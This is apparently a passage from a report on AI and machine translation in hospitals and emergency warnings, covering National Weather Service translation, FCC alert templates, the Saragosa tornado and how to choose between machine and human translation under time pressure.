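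The procurement documents describe limited uses. Staff would use the tool when they urgently need to make themselves understood, and in short appointments with quick questions about a patient's medical history. The essential requirements were ease of use, good translation in a medical context, and compliance with European data protection law. *Lost in translation* (Emerson, 2026), a December 3 newspaper column tagged with the hospital's name, treats AI translation in an emergency department as a success that other services could copy.

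That may be right for Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish, which made up 70% of the hospital's interpreter bookings. But neither the hospital nor Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) seems to have published error rates, a list of approved languages, or a rule for when staff must stop and call an interpreter. Without those, success in a busy emergency department could mean only that staff find the tool convenient. The other 30% of bookings, about 2,800 a year, probably include the languages in which the tool is most likely to fail. If the tool saves money on Ukrainian, the hospital could spend some of the savings on interpreters for those languages.

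The HSE requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent, accurate, clearly documented and "looked at by a human" (HSE's *AI and Automation Centre of Excellence (CoE)*). It is unclear whether translation tools count as high-risk, and "looked at" is a weak requirement, because a nurse can look at a Ukrainian sentence without being able to check it. The HSE also offers staff a free Emergency Multilingual Aid to use before they request an interpreter or while they wait for one. Limiting any imperfect tool to this period is sensible, because the interpreter can correct misunderstandings on arrival.

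Monash Health in Melbourne is helping a company develop a tool that translates conversations in real time, and the trial initially covers only 10 commonly spoken languages (Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). Starting with a few languages lets the hospital check each one properly. But rarer languages usually have fewer interpreters, so their speakers wait longest for the tool and have the least help without it.

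A health trust in Northern Ireland piloted a pocket device, which can translate up to 108 languages, in two emergency departments and in GP practices (Southern Trust (2024), *Pocket translation device improving patient care*). This range makes a nurse far more likely to find the patient's language on the menu, but its presence there doesn't show that the translation is safe. Awards are weak evidence of safety too. CardMedic, a system at Stepping Hill Hospital in England, is on the shortlist for two national patient experience awards (Granger (2026), *Improved translation services at Stockport NHS shortlisted for national patient experience awards*), but patients can have a good experience with a translation that contains errors they can't see.

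Most of these tools are for conversations during care, but the mother's problem begins when she leaves. Imperial College London's *AI to improve hospital discharge communication* describes the same problem in north-west London, where families often get discharge information in English or through informal, unverified translation. A hospital that buys a conversation tool may still need a separate plan for the written information families take home.

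### Choosing an option

Urgency rules out the slower, safer options. If a patient needs treatment within minutes, even a bad translation may be better than none, and staff can correct it soon afterwards. When a child is being discharged at midnight, the hospital can often make more time, even if the situation feels urgent, by giving the next dose before the family leaves, arranging a call for the morning, or keeping the child overnight if nobody can make the warning signs clear. A night in hospital is expensive, so it makes sense only when a misunderstanding could be very dangerous.

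The table assumes that the hospital has not verified the tool for medical instructions in the patient's language.

| Harm if the text is wrong | When the patient needs it | Available staff | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, such as a wrong turn to the car park | Now | Nobody who knows the language | Machine translation beside the English, with a human-written notice |
| Injury, from a wrong dose or missed warning sign | Tonight | Translator on call | Post-edited page, or a new translation if the draft is poor |
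| Injury | Tonight | Telephone interpreter but no translator | Interpreter explains the page tonight, and a reviewed translation follows |
| Injury | Tonight | Nobody, but the hospital has prepared phrases | Written or recorded phrases and a demonstration of the dose, then an interpreter's call in the morning |
| Injury | Tonight | Nobody, and no prepared phrases | Relay interpreting through a third language, and a demonstration of the dose. If the warning signs remain unclear, consider keeping the patient |
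| Death or serious injury | Within minutes | Nobody | A phrase tool if it has the right sentence, otherwise machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter, with a check afterwards |
| Serious harm, as with consent to a planned operation | In days or weeks | Interpreter and translator by appointment | Interpreter and a professionally translated or reviewed form |
| Injury, at future visits | In weeks or months | No qualified translator for the language | Find bilingual speakers, test their skills, and pay those who qualify to prepare phrases and recordings |

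## Applying the choice to emergency warnings

A nurse can keep a family for another hour while she looks for an interpreter, but a tornado warning has to go out immediately. Emergency warnings also reuse much of the same wording, and they reach thousands of people at once, who can't ask what a sentence means.

Emergency warnings repeat much of their wording, so a person can translate most of it in advance at very little cost per reader. But each warning reaches many people, which makes errors worse. If a tool gets 5% of discharge pages dangerously wrong, a hospital that hands out 100 pages misleads about five families. If it gets 5% of warnings to 1,000 Vietnamese speakers dangerously wrong, one warning in 20 misleads all of them. The average share of readers misled is the same, but misleading everyone at once can produce a disaster.

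### The National Weather Service's translation system

The US National Weather Service (NWS) long relied on bilingual forecasters to translate its bulletins by hand. It started an AI programme in 2021 and opened a public website with the translations in October 2023. Its partner is LILT, a translation company. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, describe how they adapted LILT's model to weather terms, starting with Spanish:

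1. They trained it on hurricane bulletins from 2017 to 2020 that forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, had already translated.
2. San Juan's forecasters corrected the model's drafts as they worked. The system stored each approved sentence and reused it word for word when the same English sentence came up again.
3. Language specialists built a glossary. San Juan had used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cuban and Mexican Spanish speakers didn't recognise the word, so the glossary has "tormenta eléctrica".
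4. LILT's linguists removed more than 9,000 inconsistencies and outdated terms from about 44,000 stored sentences.

Later models start with 60,000 to 80,000 words of weather text. Professional translators and bilingual meteorologists then correct a selection of new translations to keep the models up to date.

The stored sentences work much like a hospital's fixed phrases, so the riskiest part of a bulletin is any text that nobody has translated before. In the San Juan pilot, forecasters had an hour to review each translation before the system sent it. An hour is too long to delay an urgent warning, so the NWS can publish it without human review.

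The checks come afterwards. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second AI model back-translates every text, and software scores how well the result matches the original. Readers can also give each translation a thumbs up or down, and staff correct those rated down. These corrections can improve later warnings, but they come too late to help during a tornado. A notice on the website tells readers to treat the English text as the authorised version if in doubt, which doesn't help someone who can't read English.

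### What the accuracy scores measure

*Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* (Yoksoulian, 2026), a university news article, quotes Trujillo-Falcón as saying that the system translates some products in 5 to 7 minutes instead of up to an hour, with accuracy scores above 95%.

The study itself gives these figures for two kinds of hurricane bulletin, both in Spanish:

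| Bulletin | Time by hand | Time with AI, 2023 | Score, 2022 | Score, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical weather outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–3 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| Public advisory on a storm | 45–60 minutes | 5–7 minutes | 95% | 99% |

The times include a forecaster's work on the translation. The score is LILT's "word prediction accuracy", which measures how closely the model's suggestions match the text after a person has edited it. It shows how much editing the model saves, but not how many warnings contain a dangerous error. If 1% of words differ and the differences fall at random, about 45% of 60-word alerts contain at least one changed word. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but suggesting "upstairs" instead of "downstairs" lowers the score only as much as a change of style. The score also rises when a tired forecaster accepts a poor suggestion.

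LILT doesn't calculate this score for translations that go out without an editor, so the 95–99% doesn't apply to the automatic warnings. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report no accuracy figure for Samoan either. The Spanish model was trained on years of San Juan's translations, so its score is weak evidence of accuracy in a language with far less text.

The back-translation scores are no substitute for native speakers' judgment. In one example, the model translated the title "Tropical Weather Outlook" into Spanish exactly as the human translator had, but in French it used the word for "forecasts" where the human translator had used the word for "overview". Four of the five scores still rated the French higher, because its back-translation was closer to the original English. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose this short phrase to show how the scores behave, not to test the system, but it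 still shows why an agency needs native speakers to judge a sample of the automatic warnings in each language.

The NWS ranks languages partly by how many of their speakers have limited English, and its priority list now includes Somali. The dedicated translation model tested on Seattle's discharge instructions failed most often in Somali, so the NWS should test Somali warnings before publishing any. Many Indigenous and Alaska Native languages are mainly oral and have too little text to train a model, so their speakers will need human translators and recordings for now.

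### The pause of April 2025

The NWS's contract with LILT lapsed at the end of March 2025. On April 1, the agency announced that it had paused automated translation until further notice, according to the science news magazine Eos (2025). Spanish bulletins also disappeared from its weather radio network (Kemp, 2025, *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages*). On April 24, the agency's parent, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to return by April 28. A week after the announcement, staff were still restoring the last few sites, according to the climate news outlet Grist.

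English warnings continued, and forecasters and broadcasters could still translate them by hand. The NWS's Spanish phone alerts may also have continued. Kemp reported that the agency was not issuing multilingual alerts, but later official descriptions of the phone alerts mention no gap.

During one week of the pause, flash floods hit Louisiana, severe storms hit Oklahoma and Texas, and tornadoes touched down in nine states. Grist called the month a test case, but nobody seems to have measured whether the pause led fewer people to take shelter or more to be injured. The effect may have been small, because the translations were hard to find even when the service worked. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that readers had to go to a separate website and work through several menus.

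Some organisations did depend on the service. The emergency office in King County, which includes Seattle, had used it to help meet a state law on warnings for people with limited English. But the NWS's five languages could not have been enough, because the county needs at least two dozen.

Withdrawing a service can be more dangerous than never offering it. Someone who checks the Vietnamese page before every storm may take an empty page to mean no storm is coming. An agency should therefore keep a human-written notice ready in each language to tell readers that the service has stopped and where else to look.

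The service could stop again. LILT's contract was renewed for only a year in 2025, and the NWS requested no project money for fiscal year 2026 because it was waiting for guidance on the order making English the official language (Nextgov, *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says*, 2026). The programme has continued since, with 31 offices taking part in 2026.

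### Who gets a warning they can read

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the languages of US weather alerts in January 2026. According to its report, *Weather Safety* (2026), about 26 million people in the country have limited ability to understand English. The National Weather Service (NWS) sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but most of its radio and television alerts only in English. Its AI translations cover Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. About a quarter of its forecast offices were taking part in the translation project as of December 2025.

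State and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts only in English between December 2019 and December 2024. This gap may matter more than the one in National Weather Service (NWS) alerts, because state and local authorities issue evacuation orders. A Spanish speaker could understand the NWS's storm warning but be unable to read the county's order to leave.

Better translation alone wouldn't close the gap. The NWS's systems can transmit only basic Latin characters, so its Spanish phone alerts avoid some accented letters, and it can't send phone alerts in Chinese. The AI translations therefore mostly reach people who look for them, while the alerts that set off people's phones are only in English and Spanish.

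GAO recommended that the NWS set measurable goals for the project and work out what money and staff it needs. NOAA agreed. One useful goal would be a maximum rate of dangerous errors in each language, measured on unedited warnings.

### Templates and free translation

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, has chosen templates for phone alerts. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) requires participating phone companies to support 18 standard alerts from June 2028, including ones for tornadoes, fires and unsafe drinking water. The alerts will be in English, 13 other written languages and American Sign Language.

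To use a template, the authority picks the type of emergency and fills in its own name, the place, the time and an optional web link. The phone then shows the prepared text in the language its owner has set, if that is one of the 13, with the English version underneath.

The table compares this with the other ways to translate a warning.

| | Template | Automatic translation | Translation by a bilingual forecaster |
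|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate once the blanks are full | About a minute | 10 minutes to an hour for hurricane bulletins |
| Accuracy | People can check every fixed sentence in advance | Unmeasured in most languages | Usually good, but terms vary between translators |
| Local detail | Names, times and a link, none of them translated | Anything in the English, with a risk of error | Anything in the English |
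| Main gap | Emergencies and languages without a template | Languages without enough training text | Hours and languages without staff |

Templates are safest for sentences that everyone needs, such as an instruction to move to high ground. They're much less suitable for evacuation routes. The FCC rejected a general evacuation template because people could panic or ignore an order to leave that doesn't explain the danger. It kept a fire template that includes an instruction to evacuate, but the route has to be given on a linked page. New York City's prepared thunderstorm message similarly covers "all or part" of the city and refers readers to a website or phone line for the location and timing (NYC Emergency Management's *Notify NYC*).

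Counties could reduce this problem with more specific sentences, such as "Drive towards ___" and "Do not use ___". The blanks would hold only road and place names, spelled as they are on the signs. The FCC leaves the blanks in its own templates untranslated because translating them could increase confusion, particularly in languages read from right to left or with grammar different from English. An untranslated name may still fit awkwardly, so native speakers should test the finished message with the blanks filled in.

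The FCC chose the country's most widely spoken languages for its templates, so German and Italian have them but Somali and Tigrinya don't. It considered adding languages by need but found no agreed way to select them. A county with many Tigrinya speakers will have to prepare its own sentences in Tigrinya.

Free translation can fill these gaps, but some of it will happen outside any approved system. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that emergency staff already use chatbots, although most agencies don't allow it. In October 2026, a local emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's incorrect graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds. If an agency blocks a language without offering an alternative, someone under pressure may well paste the order into a chatbot. Even a perfect translation would repeat any mistake in the English,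 so someone needs to check the English first.

### Bad translations and missing warnings

People often cite the tornado that struck Saragosa, Texas, on May 22, 1987, as an example of a deadly translation. In the popular version, which Yoksoulian repeats, a Spanish-language radio station broadcast a literal translation of the warning, which failed because Spanish has no equivalent of "warning".

The original research, *The Lack of Warnings Before the Saragosa Tornado* (Aguirre, 1988), gives a different account. It reports 29 deaths and 121 injuries. The radio operator had to translate a technical English message under pressure. He couldn't remember his exact words, but thought he had probably said "aviso de tornado". "Aviso" can mean news or advice, so it may have sounded less urgent than the English.

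Only two of the residents Aguirre interviewed had received an official warning in any language, and both had seen it on English-language television. Many households were probably watching a Spanish cable channel that didn't carry weather warnings. The town had no sirens, the weather looked normal, and no officials came to alert anyone. The radio station broadcast the warning in both languages from about 8:00 p.m., more than 20 minutes before the tornado hit (*Tornado Warning Dissemination*), but few residents seem to have heard it.

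Aguirre interviewed only about 16 residents, and most people whose homes were destroyed had already left. Even so, Saragosa is better evidence of the harm done by warnings that don't reach people than by bad translations. The warnings that worked came from people who saw the tornado and ran to tell their neighbours, usually less than two minutes before it struck.

However, Spanish speakers in a survey reported by NOAA ranked "aviso" as less urgent than "alerta", "amenaza" (threat) or "emergencia". In *Translating Watches and Warnings* (2020), Carreno, a meteorologist at a Spanish-language station in Dallas, also finds the word too passive and notes that other stations use different words. An AI model trained on human translations will learn such words too. Its accuracy score will still be high, because the score measures agreement with the human editors, not whether readers take shelter.

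Professional translators make mistakes in warnings too. The FCC paid a translation service to draft its templates and then asked native speakers and community organisations to review them. Their comments led to changes in seven of the 13 languages, and some of the changes corrected errors. Nobody commented on the Arabic, Italian or Portuguese drafts, so these got less outside checking. An agency should pay at least one independent reader per language instead of relying on volunteers.

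Software can also spoil a good translation after an agency publishes it. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the National Hurricane Center posted a correct Spanish message on Facebook. Facebook's automatic translation turned the Spanish term for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness" for English-speaking readers. They could find the English original elsewhere, but a Tigrinya speaker who sees a similar error may have nothing to compare it with.

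Individual cases show that abstaining can do harm as severe as a bad translation can. In 2013, a Spanish-speaking family near El Reno, Oklahoma, sheltered from a tornado in a drainage ditch. They had received no warning of flash floods, and all of them drowned (Nexus Media News). Trujillo-Falcón told Kemp that in Kentucky in 2021, another Spanish-speaking family misunderstood an English alert as telling them to go upstairs. A Spanish alert then told them to go to the lowest floor, and they moved down just before the storm destroyed the upper floor. These cases can't show how often translation saves lives, and the Kentucky alert came before the NWS published its AI translations.

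### One evacuation order in two languages

Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town, and the county wants to send this order: "Wildfire near Mill Creek. Leave now. Drive north on Highway 12. Do not use Mill Bridge." The county's translation tool is verified for Spanish but not for Tigrinya. To rely on the tool for the Spanish version, the county needs good test results on evacuation orders that include directions, road names and pairs such as "use" and "do not use", not just on hurricane bulletins.

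The error limit described earlier still applies, but delay now has a cost of its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people in the area read each language and no English:

- The tool has a 5% chance of a dangerous error in Spanish and a 50% chance in Tigrinya. An error would put 200 of the 1,000 readers in danger.
- A bilingual reader needs six minutes to check the text and catches every error. Each minute of delay leaves three people without enough time to escape.
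- If the order goes out only in English, 60 people don't leave in time.

| Response | People in danger on average, Spanish | People in danger on average, Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| Send the machine translation at once | 10 | 100 |
| Send it after a six-minute check | 18 | 18 |
| Send only the English | 60 | 60 |

The county should send the Spanish machine translation immediately, with the English warning. A bilingual reader should check it as it goes out, and the county should send a correction if necessary. If the fire is still hours away, a six-minute delay would do almost no harm, so the reader should check the translation before the county sends it.

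For the Tigrinya warning, the county should wait for the check if it can reach a qualified reader within a few minutes. If it can't, even sending the English alone is better on these figures than sending an unchecked translation. The machine translation would do less harm than the English only if its chance of a dangerous error were below 30%, and nobody has measured that chance. A paramedic with one patient can take more of a risk with an unverified tool because the patient's reaction may reveal a mistake, whereas the county can't see whether 1,000 people are heading for the wrong bridge.

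The county would do better to prepare the warning before the fire season. A human translator can translate "There is a wildfire near ___. Leave now. Drive towards ___. Do not use ___." into Tigrinya, and a second speaker can check and record it. Translating a text this short would take only a few minutes. During the fire, staff only have to fill in the names and check them against a map.

Phone alerts can't yet carry the Tigrinya script, so the English alert should include a link to a page with the Tigrinya text, the recording and a map of the open road. The county should also send the recording to local radio stations and Tigrinya community groups, and send officers door to door in areas where many Tigrinya speakers live. An interpreter can then answer calls and record a new message if the route changes.
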